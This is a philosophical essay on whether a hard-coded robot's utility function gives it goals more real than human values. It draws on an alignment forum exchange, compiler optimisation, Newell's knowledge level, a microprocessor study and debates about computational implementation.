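# Does a robot with a hard-coded utility function have goals in a deeper sense than people do?

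## What is the puzzle about the hard-coded robot?

People often explain what a machine does by naming a goal. They say that a chess program wants to win, or that a thermostat wants the house at 20 degrees. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk describes a fact about the machine or only helps the speaker predict what it will do, and they have much the same disagreement about what people want. A robot whose programmer has written its goal into the source code seems like the clearest possible case of a machine that really has a goal, because anyone with access to the code can read the goal there. The puzzle is whether this makes the robot's goal more real than a person's. Charlie Steiner and John Wentworth, who both write about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), ran into this question in 2020 while arguing in the comments under Wentworth's *The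 Pointers Problem* (2020), a post about human values on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth brought in the robot as an analogy.

### Utility functions, world models and levels of description

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent is to prefer. An agent, in this usage, is anything that chooses among actions. A world model is the agent's internal representation of how things stand and what its actions would bring about. Since the agent is rarely certain what an action will lead to, the world model supplies a probability for each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

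$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability the world model gives to *o* if the agent takes *a*, and *u(o)* is the utility of *o*.

Suppose a programmer builds a robot that shelves boxes. Its utility function assigns 10 to a box on the shelf, 0 to a box still on the floor at the end of the shift and −50 to a broken box. According to its world model, working fast shelves nine boxes in ten and breaks the tenth, so the expected utility per box is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Working slowly shelves seven boxes in ten and leaves three on the floor, for an expected utility of 7, so the robot works slowly. This choice depends on both the utility function and the world model. The robot would work fast if the programmer had set the utility of a broken box at −10, which would raise the expected utility of working fast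 to 8, or had kept the −50 but set the chance of breakage at 2 percent, which would raise it to 8.8.

"Hard-coded" means that the programmer wrote both parts by hand, whereas many current systems would learn them from data. The robot's camera delivers pixels, and the robot has to work out from them whether the box is on the shelf. The box's location is a latent variable, which is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers and does not directly observe.

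A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a physical system. The shelving robot's source code has a function named "utility" that returns 10 for a shelved box. The same machine at the same moment can also be described in assembly code, the list of elementary instructions that the processor carries out, as numbers moving between memory addresses. An electrical engineer can describe it as a pattern of voltages across transistors, and a physicist can describe it as a very large number of atoms, but none of these three descriptions contains the word "utility".

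### The exchange between Steiner and Wentworth

Wentworth's post models a human as an idealised agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's utility function takes latent variables as inputs, such as the happiness of people the agent will never meet. An AI system that tries to help this agent has a different world model, so someone has to specify what in that model, or in the world, corresponds to the agent's variables. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. For simplicity, he gives the agent a "Cartesian boundary", meaning that it stands outside the world it reasons about and only exchanges observations and actions with it, like someone playing a video game.

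Steiner replied that one of the problems in the post is easier in reality than in this toy model. The toy agent's true values are one definite function, and the AI succeeds only if it maximises that function. Real people, he wrote, have no unique set of true values, nor even a unique model of the world. Anyone who speaks of a person's values has chosen one vocabulary for describing the world, and some other vocabularies have no place for values. So nobody can require an AI to maximise people's true values, but one can ask it to model people, set standards for the modelling, and ask it to satisfy the values it finds in the model. Steiner found this somewhat reassuring. He expected better results from that task than from trying to recover a hidden function, especially given complications such as poor introspection or people's wish to dismiss some of their own behaviour as bias.

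Wentworth did not follow, and Steiner himself at first found his comment hard to understand when he reread it ten months later. Wentworth agreed that people fall short of the ideal maximiser and think at several levels of abstraction, but he objected that having several sub-models is not the same as having several distinct world models. He also saw no link to the Cartesian boundary. And if people did have more than one set of values, Steiner's advice seemed to be to pick one set and satisfy it, which looked wrong to him. Steiner may have meant only that people contain sub-models, or subagents (parts that can themselves be described as having preferences). In that case, a modest extension of the toy model would cover them, and the problem would be just as hard.

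Steiner replied that he meant the many abstractions an observer can apply to a person, not the ones a person thinks with. He compared the problem to asking whether there is a true rational approximation of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember but off by about 0.14. The fraction 22/7 is off by about 0.0013, and 355/113 is off by less than a millionth but harder to remember. Which is best depends on how much precision someone will give up for simplicity, so none of them is the true one. He wrote that human values are similar, except that they involve "approximately one bajillion" trade-offs instead of one.

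Pi is a definite number that all these fractions approximate, so Steiner's comparison works only if human values have nothing corresponding to pi, or if what corresponds to it is not a set of values. His earlier post, *Humans aren't agents: what then for value learning?*, shows how he would defend the comparison. It describes a thermostat with one sensor, one set point and one output that turns on the furnace when the house is too cold. An observer can describe the thermostat as wanting the house at the set point. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. The observer can revise the description to cover blocked vents too. Each such revision adds detail about the mechanism and leaves less for the wanting to explain, until what remains is roughly that the thermostat "wants" to raise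 its output signal when the input voltage falls below the voltage set by the dial. At that point the observer may as well explain the thermostat's behavior with physics alone.

Steiner thinks people are like this. In his ancestors' environment, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Given Doritos, he eats those, so an observer has to say he wants things that taste good. Given heroin, he acts like someone who wants more heroin, and anatomy and chemistry become the observer's best way to explain him. He concludes that there is no "One True level of idealization" at which to find the true values. In the pi comparison, every description approximates the physical person, and a fully exact description would not include wants.

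The choice among descriptions matters mainly when they disagree, and for those cases Steiner's post refers readers to Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Alexander notes that Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank happiest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. Two people may have learned the word "happy" from the same easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and may agree on nearly every comparison. They can still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, and the examples don't determine which of them has the concept right. Alexander thinks the same is true of moral theories, which mostly agree about ordinary life but diverge wildly in extreme cases.

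Steiner also explained that the Cartesian boundary matters because an agent outside its world could simply define its values as whatever the logic of its mind specifies as its values. Humans can't do this, so they have to specify values by how they affect behaviour, which requires first deciding how to divide the world into categories such as "human behaviour". Steiner admitted that the first approach presupposes an agent able to look into its own workings, and said he would be mistaken on this point if Wentworth did not want to presuppose that.

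Wentworth then understood Steiner's point and agreed with much of it. He agreed that human values probably form only a partial order, leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. (He thought this changed little, since such a person can be represented as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking and each with the trouble about latent variables.) He also agreed that human values make no sense in a description of a person as atoms, and that an observer can model the physical system that makes up a person as wanting different things at different levels. But he denied that "human values" therefore has no unique, well-defined referent, meaning the thing in the world that a phrase or variable stands for.

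Wentworth imagined a robot into which he has hard-coded a utility function and a world model. At the level of atoms, he wrote, its goals are no more real than human values are. Someone who models the robot as an electronic circuit may ascribe different goals to it than someone who models it as assembly code. It may also have subsystems "with their own little control loops", which measure a quantity, compare it with a reference value and act to reduce the difference, as the thermostat does. Yet Wentworth saw no ambiguity in what he means by "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot". The phrase expresses a concept in his own world model, and that model determines the level of description to which the concept belongs. He thought it pretty clear that the phrase corresponds to some unambiguous thing in the real world, though specifying exactly what that thing is would be another instance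 of the pointers problem. He ended by asking Steiner whether he was still missing something.

### Many descriptions and no referent

Wentworth separates two claims. The first, many descriptions, is that observers can correctly describe one physical system as wanting different things. The second, no referent, is that a phrase such as "human values" or "the robot's values" picks out no single thing. In programming, a type signature states what kind of thing a function takes in and what kind it gives back. Wentworth says the two claims have different type signatures because many descriptions concerns a physical system, while no referent concerns a concept in somebody's model of the world.

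A phrase can have a definite referent even when the thing it concerns can be described in many ways. A pack of playing cards, for example, can be counted as one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards. "How many are on the table?" has no definite answer until the speaker says what to count, but "How many cards are on the table?" does, even though the pack can still be counted in other ways. Similarly, "hard-coded" refers to what the programmer did in source code, so the phrase excludes any goals an engineer might find in the robot's voltages. The inference from many descriptions to no referent needs the extra premise that the speaker's words do not select one of the descriptions. That premise is false for the robot, which is enough to show that the inference is invalid without it.

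An invalid inference can still have a true conclusion, so the robot example helps Wentworth less than it may seem to. His phrase is precise because someone wrote the robot's code, and nobody has written down a person's values in that way. Whether "human values" picks out one description depends on the speaker's concept of a person. In the comments under *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner says he uses several models of himself, all "vague and fallible". If other people are like him, the premise that fails for the robot may well hold for people. Wentworth would then need a separate argument that the ordinary concept of human values is about as specific as a programmer's concept of a piece of code.

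His phrase refers to a utility function, but the puzzle is about goals. A careless programmer could write a utility function into the shelving robot and forget to connect it to the part of the program that chooses actions. "The utility function I hard-coded" would still refer only to those lines, but hardly anyone would call them the robot's goal.

### Four answers

Steiner gives the most usable account of what it would be to have goals in a deeper sense, though he denies that people have them. In those same comments, he says that people want things in the sense that models with wants in them are useful for predicting people. They do not "Really Want" things, because that would require a unique, privileged function from a person's physical state to the things the person wants. Comparing the robot and the person by this standard could give four different results.

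Perhaps the robot has goals in a deeper sense than people do. Its program contains an explicit ranking of outcomes, which its programmer can print out and check, and as far as anyone knows a brain contains nothing like it. Steiner's remark about the shortcut suggests the same, although he was describing an ideal agent outside its world, not a machine made of atoms.

Perhaps people have goals in a deeper sense than the robot does. A commenter on Steiner's earlier post quotes an old exchange about another robot, in which a user named steven0461 asks who cares what the robot "actually wants". He answers that the robot certainly doesn't, whereas humans do care what they actually want, because they have additional structure that the robot lacks. The commenter identifies that structure with introspection. On this view, people care about their own desires and can question them, while the hard-coded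 function matters to the programmer.

Someone who fully accepts the thermostat argument will say that neither has goals in the deeper sense. Steiner calls the model in which a thermostat wants things a "convenient fiction", and thinks it a mistake to ask what the thermostat really wants once all the physical facts are known. The shelving robot is far more complex, but a physicist could in principle predict its behavior, too, without mentioning a goal.

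The remaining possibility is that the robot and the person both have goals, which are equally real at the levels of description where goals appear. Similarly, a gas has a temperature although none of its atoms has one, and few people conclude that temperature is a fiction. Under this answer, as under the previous one, the robot and the person do not differ in whether they really have goals. Wentworth claims only this lack of difference in the sentence about atoms, so the sentence is consistent with either answer.

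The choice between those two depends a good deal on what "real" means. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes a fairly undemanding sense, using the example of a "squirgle", a strange computer-generated object that exists only on a television screen. A viewer can nevertheless recognise it over time, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. Wentworth uses a computer-generated apple in the same way in the comments under another post, *We Don't Know Our Own Values*. He says there that the main next question is when, and to what extent, the "values" people think they are learning about refer to anything.

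## What becomes of the utility function between source code and atoms?

Wentworth's phrase "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" refers to some lines of source code, but the machine that carries the boxes is made of atoms. Whether the phrase also refers to something inside the machine depends on what happens to those lines as the code is translated into physical operations.

Suppose the programmer gives the shelving robot a simpler utility function: ten points for each box it shelves, minus one point for each minute it spends. The robot has three options. It can fetch a nearby box, which takes 2 minutes and succeeds nine times in ten. It can fetch a pallet of two boxes from the far end of the warehouse, which takes 6 minutes and succeeds six times in ten (when it fails, neither box reaches the shelf). Or it can stay where it is. The expected utilities are

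$$EU(\text{near}) = 0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$$
$$EU(\text{far}) = 0.6 \times 20 - 6 = 6$$
$$EU(\text{stay}) = 0$$

so the robot fetches the near box.

### One choice at five levels

In the programming language C++, the programmer might write this as follows, with the chances in tenths to keep to whole numbers:

```
int utility(int boxes, int minutes) {
    return 10 * boxes - minutes;
}

int near_box   = (9 * utility(1, 2) + 1 * utility(0, 2)) / 10;
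int far_pallet = (6 * utility(2, 6) + 4 * utility(0, 6)) / 10;
int stay       = utility(0, 0);

if (near_box >= far_pallet && near_box >= stay) fetch_near_box();
else if (far_pallet >= stay) fetch_far_pallet();
else wait();
```

The first three lines are the utility function. The world model is reduced to a few numbers, such as a 90% chance of one box after two minutes. Someone reading this code would say that the robot wants to get boxes onto the shelf quickly. But much of that interpretation comes from the names. If the programmer had used "f", "a" and "b" instead of "utility", "boxes" and "minutes", the robot would behave the same way, but the reader would see only a rule that multiplies one number by ten and subtracts another.

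A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. If it translates the code above line by line, the resulting instructions load numbers into the processor's registers (its small working stores), multiply and subtract them, save a 7 and a 6 at two memory addresses, compare them and jump to one of three routines. The names in the source code are gone, and the number ten may be gone too, because compilers often calculate ten times a number by adding the number to four times itself and doubling the result. Someone who had only the assembly code would see a search for the largest of three numbers, and might say that the machine wants the number at a certain address to be as high as possible. That is a different goal, because a machine that had it would do better to write a large number at the address than to fetch a box.

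The compare instruction sends the two scores to a comparator, a circuit that takes two binary numbers and signals which is greater. (Many processors equivalently subtract one number from the other and check the sign.) In binary, 7 is 0111 and 6 is 0110. The leftmost digit that differs settles the comparison. Here that is the last digit, so the robot's preference for the near box comes down to a difference between two wires. An electrical engineer would say that the comparator is for finding the greater of two numbers. A moment later it may check whether a loop has run often enough, so it isn't specific to boxes. Elsewhere the engineer would find circuits that keep the wheels at a set speed or protect the battery, and might ascribe goals to those.

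In terms of voltages, one of the two wires is at perhaps 2.9 volts and the other at 0.2. At this level there are no numbers, only voltages that settle near one of two values. A reader determined to find a goal might say that each part of the circuit tries to move away from the voltages in between.

At the level of atoms, there are more electrons on one strip of metal than on another. An enormous number of different arrangements of atoms count as a score of 7, but the physicist has no term that groups them together. If she had to name a goal, she might say that the robot tends towards thermal equilibrium, as does everything else in the warehouse.

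### What the compiler can leave out

A compiler doesn't have to translate source code line by line. The chapter *General principles* in a draft of the C++ standard requires it to preserve only the program's observable behaviour, which means what the program writes to files, its exchanges with interactive devices and its use of any data that the programmer has marked "volatile". Programmers call this the "as-if" rule, because a compiler may ignore the standard's other requirements as long as the result is as if it had obeyed them.

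Every number in the robot's program is fixed when the compiler runs. The compiler can work out that utility(1, 2) is 8 and utility(0, 2) is −2, which makes the near box's score (72 − 2) / 10 = 7. It can likewise compute 6 for the far pallet and 0 for staying put. Since 7 is at least 6 and at least 0, the first condition always holds. The compiler can therefore drop the utility function, the three scores and the other two options, and leave a single jump to the routine that fetches the near box.

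Real compilers routinely do this kind of thing. The textbook *Hands-On High Performance Programming with Qt 5* describes a function that adds up all the whole numbers below a limit. When a program calls it with the limit 20, the compiler replaces the whole calculation with one instruction that loads the answer, 190. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, shows a compiler replacing a loop that computes this sum with the formula v(v − 1)/2, where v is the limit, even when the limit is not known in advance. This surprised Godbolt, who has worked with compilers for more than twenty years. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, from the same series, he wrote four versions of a function that adds two numbers, one of them using a loop, and the compiler reduced all four to the same code.

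So another programmer, who has never heard of utility functions, could write the single line "fetch_near_box();" and end up with the same instructions in her robot. The two robots would have the same hardware and the same program in memory, and would differ only in how the program got there. If having goals in a deeper sense depends on what a machine is like now, then either both robots have them or neither does, and the utility function in the first programmer's source code makes no difference. The first programmer could also turn off the optimisation and recompile. The utility function would then be in the robot, but nobody could tell by watching it fetch boxes.

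In the optimised case, Wentworth's phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" still refers to something definite, but that is some text on the programmer's computer, and "into the robot" is no longer accurate. Wentworth could fairly answer that his robot also had a world model, which is for keeping track of things that change.

A robot that recalculates its scores from fresh sensor data is a different case. The programmer marks the sensor readings as volatile, which tells the compiler that something outside the program may change them. WG21's *Deprecating volatile*, a proposal to the committee that maintains C++, traces the keyword to a problem in early Unix code. A program waited for a key press by repeatedly reading the keyboard's status. A compiler that read the status once and reused the value would have left the program waiting forever. The keyword requires the compiler to keep every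 reading, even one it can apparently prove is useless.

Suppose the robot measures how many minutes *t* the near box will take, and everything else stays fixed. The near box scores 9 − *t* and the far pallet scores 6, so the robot chooses the near box whenever *t* is 3 or less. The as-if rule allows the compiler to keep just that test. The machine would take one reading, compare it with 3 and go to the box or the pallet. The 3 was calculated from the programmer's ten points per box, the chances of success and the time for the pallet, but nobody could recover those values from it. A reader of the binary (the compiled program) would find something like Steiner's thermostat, and might conclude that the robot dislikes trips of more than three minutes.

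The more the readings vary, the less the compiler can work out in advance. If both times, both chances of success and the number of boxes on the pallet come from sensors, any correct binary has to trade boxes against minutes at the right rate for every combination of readings. A table storing the answer for each combination would also work, but with a hundred possible values for each of the five readings it would need ten billion entries, so in practice the robot has to calculate the answer.

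To tell these machines apart, an engineer can find the place where the calculating robot multiplies by ten and change the ten to thirty. The near box now scores 0.9 × 30 − 2 = 25 and the far pallet 0.6 × 60 − 6 = 30, so the robot sets off for the pallet, and its choices in all other situations shift to match. The table robot has no such place, so the engineer would have to rewrite every affected entry. Nothing in the robot with the single jump corresponds to the value of a box. This is a good reason to say that the calculating robot contains a utility function, while the other two only behave as if they did.

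### Why bits are more than an observer's choice

Steiner's argument assumes that an observer chooses the vocabulary used to describe a system. But the observer has much less choice than this suggests in at least one step between source code and atoms, the one from voltages to binary digits.

Suppose every circuit in the robot sends out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1, but accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2.0 volts as a 1. The 0.4-volt difference on each side is the noise margin. If interference from a motor pushes a 0 from 0.4 up to 0.7 volts, the next circuit still treats it as a 0 and sends out at most 0.4 volts again. Each stage removes the disturbance, whereas an ordinary amplifier would pass it along and enlarge it. If an observer drew the line at 0.2 volts instead, calling 0.1 volts a 0 and 0.3 volts a 1, those digits would be useless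 for predicting what the machine does next, because the next circuit treats both voltages alike.

Error correction does the same job for stored digits. The simplest version stores each digit three times and takes the majority. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

The protection is not perfect. If the third digit of the near box's score flips, 0111 becomes 0101, which is 5, and the robot drives to the far pallet. The source code would not explain why. Allen Newell (1980) makes this point about computers in general in *The Knowledge Level*, a talk he gave as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He says that a computer's levels are approximations, and that errors at a lower level can produce behaviour the higher level cannot explain.

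Newell nevertheless insisted that the levels are more than points of view. An observer can consider the mass of any object and ignore its colour and shape. The step from voltages to digits is different, because only a special class of electronic circuits can be described in terms of digits. Engineers can build such circuits to order, but "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist," as Newell put it, so they can't do the same for just any level they imagine.

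This seems right about digits but helps less with goals. Noise margins don't determine which of the two voltage ranges stands for 1, and swapping the labels changes which function the circuit seems to compute. They also protect mistakes, so if the programmer types 100 where she meant 10, the memory will preserve the 100 as reliably as it would have preserved the 10.

### Goals above the program

Newell proposed that goals belong to a level above the program, which he called the knowledge level. A system at this level is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. Under its only law, the principle of rationality, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. This law lets an observer predict what the agent will do without knowing how it works inside. For example, anyone who knows that a colleague wants lunch, and that she knows where the canteen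 is, can predict where she will go at noon.

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. He denied that any structure in the machine is the knowledge. His example was a chess position, where a good player might act on whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can do so next move, or whether it can if the bishop moves. Such facts have no obvious end, so a table of them would have to be infinite. A finite machine can only produce them as it needs them, by running processes on its data.

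Newell counted goals as a kind of knowledge, so the same holds for them. In the program, the robot's goal corresponds to the utility function together with the processes that use it, including those that compare the scores and jump to a routine that starts the motors. The careless programmer's unconnected utility function does not count as the robot's goal because it plays no part in producing the robot's behavior.

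Newell had reservations about utility functions. The principle of rationality often fails to settle what an agent will do, especially when its goals conflict. Newell recalled Frank Stockton's story of a princess whose lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. The story ends after the princess, who knows which is which, signals a door to him. Newell said that even complete information about what she knows and wants would not reveal which door she chose. One could remove this uncertainty by assigning the agent a preference over every combination of circumstances, but Newell thought that this abandons the enterprise, because the preferences then determine the actions directly and the agent's knowledge plays no part. This criticism does not apply to the calculating robot, because its points are assigned to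 boxes and minutes, and it needs its estimates of chances and times to choose an action. Newell allowed expected-value calculations of this sort as an extension of his principle.

Newell believed that the knowledge level exists in the same sense as the levels below it. He contrasted this view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Someone who takes Dennett's "intentional stance" also predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, but Newell read Dennett as saying that the levels depend on the observer.

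Newell's argument for the lower levels does not extend easily to goals. Most circuits have no digital description, but an observer could describe almost anything as pursuing some goal, even a stone, which could be said to know where it is and want to stay there. Without a rule that excludes the stone, goals seem more like mass, which every object has, than like digits, and by Newell's own test they would then be a mere abstraction. He might reply that the stone's goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts, whereas an observer can use the robot's goal to predict its behavior without knowing how it works. That is reasonable, but it makes the difference one of usefulness, which is close to what Steiner says about people. The robot also has nothing like a noise margin for its goals. When the flipped digit sends it to the far pallet, no mechanism compares the trip with the goal and turns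 the robot round. Newell described the knowledge level as a hypothesis that could prove "dead wrong".

David Marr, who studied vision, also put goals at the top, but he meant something different by them. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces the scheme from Marr's book *Vision*. The computational level covers what the goal of a computation is, why it is appropriate and what strategy can achieve it. The next level covers how the system represents its input and output, and what algorithm turns one into the other. The lowest level covers how all this happens physically. For the robot, the goal of the computation is to choose the trip with the best balance of boxes and minutes. A formula, a threshold of three minutes and a table of stored answers are different algorithms that can serve this goal, and silicon is one way to implement any of them physically.

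The philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir (2015) warn against confusing Marr's levels, which are levels of analysis, with levels of organisation, in which a whole sits above its parts. One can therefore ask all three of Marr's questions about the comparator alone, as well as about the entire robot. They add in the abstract of *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* that the computational level considers the wider environment, which determines the computations that a mechanism "needs to perform (and may fail to perform)".

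Marr and Newell differ on whether a robot with a mistake in its program is failing at its task. Suppose the programmer types a plus sign instead of the minus, so that the robot gains a point for every minute it spends. The near box now scores 9 + 2 = 11 and the far pallet 12 + 6 = 18, so the robot goes for the pallet. An observer who follows Newell ascribes whatever goal predicts the behaviour, and so concludes that this robot likes long trips. Someone who follows Marr can say that the computation is supposed to get boxes onto the shelf quickly, because that is what the warehouse needs, and that the robot is doing it badly. Both answers make sense because they address different questions, but the code matches the goal that Newell's observer ascribes. Marr's answer comes largely from outside the machine, so it does little to show whether the machine itself has the goal.

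### Three games on one chip

The discussion so far has started with the source code. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) worked in the opposite direction. They treated a processor as if it were a brain and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it. Since engineers understand the processor completely, anyone can check the results against how it actually works.

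The processor was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. An earlier project had dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, which is far more than anyone can record from a brain. Jonas and Kording ran it with three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The games ran too slowly to play, so the "behaviour" Jonas and Kording studied was the machine starting up each one.

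In their best-known experiment, Jonas and Kording forced the chip's transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who got this result from a brain might conclude that some parts were specialized for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a different game would probably give a different list.

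Other methods did little better. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the five the paper shows have no direct connection with brightness. A method that sorts components by their connections found several types of transistor on a chip that physically has only one. Another method tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the processor collects results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor but explain little about what it does.

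None of the methods revealed what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders are part of a unit that does arithmetic.

The same thing would happen with the robot. Suppose an experimenter forces the line that carries the first digit of the far pallet's score to 1. The score changes from 0110 (6) to 1110 (14), and the robot goes for the pallet. The experimenter could report that the line is necessary for fetching near boxes, although it carries the first digit of any number that passes along it.

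The three games also ran on the same transistors, and the program in memory made the machine run *Donkey Kong*. If the robot uses a general-purpose processor, the rule that gives it ten points per box is in memory too. An engineer could map every connection on the processor without finding that rule, because the connections are the same whatever the utility function is. She would be wrong to conclude from her map that the robot has no utility function.

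The usual methods could not find an adder in a chip with 3,510 transistors, even with perfect recordings, so their failure to find anything like an explicit utility function in a brain is weak evidence that there is none. This weakens one reason for thinking that the robot has goals in a deeper sense than people do, but it is not evidence that brains contain utility functions. Jonas and Kording also caution against generalising from processors to brains, which evolved and work very differently, although they see little reason to think that the methods would be more meaningful for brains.

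Their study did not look for goals, and a chip that starts up a game nobody plays is unlikely to have any. The study is relevant to goals only to the extent that finding a goal in a circuit requires finding the computation first. To find the computation more reliably, the researchers would have liked to control exactly which instructions the chip was running during each experiment, and to use methods that search for hierarchical structure. Above all, they would have liked better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. But they note that even this search requires a good understanding of binary encoding, so the searcher must already know how voltages represent numbers.

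## Does the hardware settle which function the robot computes?

The engineers who designed the robot's chip know which voltages stand for which digits. The question is whether a physicist with a complete description of the hardware but no manual could work this out too, and so tell that the robot picks the larger of two scores. Philosophers treat this as a question about implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. If the hardware does not settle the answer, the robot's utility function depends on which description an observer chooses, as Steiner thinks human values do.

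### The rock and the wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most extreme answer in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary object carries out the computation of every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. His example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

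1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Call the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute *s*₁, the set for the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Since no total state recurs, these sets do not overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever its total state belongs to *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it belongs to *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
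4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa*, which matches the automaton's ABABABA.

The same method works for any other sequence. An observer could map the rock's first minute to reading the robot's sensors, the second to scoring the near box, the third to scoring the far pallet and the fourth to comparing the scores. John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990, that his wall would be running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

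Such mappings may contain the whole computation. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the list 1, 2, 3, ... would "implement" any program in the same way, with each number standing for one step. Nobody could use the rock to find out which trip the robot will choose, because drawing up the mapping requires already knowing the answer.

### What Chalmers requires of an implementation

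Some critics object that Putnam's states are unnatural, since "the first, third, fifth or seventh minute's worth of states" is not a kind of thing found in physics. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude Putnam's. He objects instead that an automaton's rules cover what would happen as well as what does happen. For example, if the machine were in state A, however it got there, it would go to B.

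Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have left all seven sets, and nothing in the proof guarantees that *b* would still have followed *a*. Second, nothing in the rock corresponds to the states the automaton did not reach during those seven minutes. The robot's program covers what the robot would do if the pallet were closer, while the rock's mapping covers only one sequence of events, which Chalmers calls a trace. He says that matching a trace falls well short of implementing the automaton.

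He then shows that this reply is too weak as it stands. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens outside, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Write [*i*, *j*] for clock state *i* with dial setting *j*. An observer can map [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on to the states the automaton actually goes through. If some state never comes up, the observer maps [1,2] to it, and [2,2], [3,2] and so on to the states that would follow it. Each of the automaton's rules then holds for every state, including those that never occur. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

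Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, but a simpler machine can still do it. Chalmers imagines two machines that answer 0 to every number, but the second first checks whether the number is prime. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, an observer can map its states to those of the second so that all the second machine's rules hold. By this standard, the robot that looks up its trips in a stored table would need only a dial and a log of its sensor readings to implement the program of the robot that calculates them.

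Chalmers therefore proposes a different kind of automaton, whose state is a list of separate components. To implement it, a system needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values. In the calculating robot, separate regions hold the points per box, the chance of success, the minutes for the trip and the resulting score. Changing the points must change the score by the right amount, whatever the chance and the minutes are. The table robot has no region for the points per box, so it fails this condition however complete its log is. The condition is a more precise version of the earlier test of changing the ten to thirty.

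Chalmers left two problems open. First, an artificial system could still satisfy his conditions if every component recorded the previous values of all the others. With three components, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. No such machine could exist in practice, but Chalmers thinks a correct definition should exclude it anyway, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule. Second, the requirement that each component occupy a distinct region may be too strict, because ordinary computers move a value from one part of memory to another. But without that requirement, a component could correspond to any pattern across the whole machine, and the new automata would be as easy to imitate as the old ones.

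In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues only that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a limited period, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This may matter for his dispute with Chalmers about minds, but it does not help someone who wants to attribute the robot's goal to the rock, because having that goal includes being ready to choose differently if the pallet were closer.

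Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock but still allow more than one description of the robot. He accepts that most systems implement several automata, and says that each description is objectively correct. Shagrir argues that, under the available theories of implementation, one physically possible system can implement several complex automata at once.

### Maximum or minimum?

A single logic gate shows how two descriptions can fit equally well. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe a gate that treats 0.2 to 0.7 volts as low and 1.0 to 1.5 volts as high. Its output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high stand for 1, but they could let it stand for 0:

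| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the function AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Chalmers's reply to Putnam rules out neither function, because each digit has its own wire and the gate would respond correctly to every combination of inputs.

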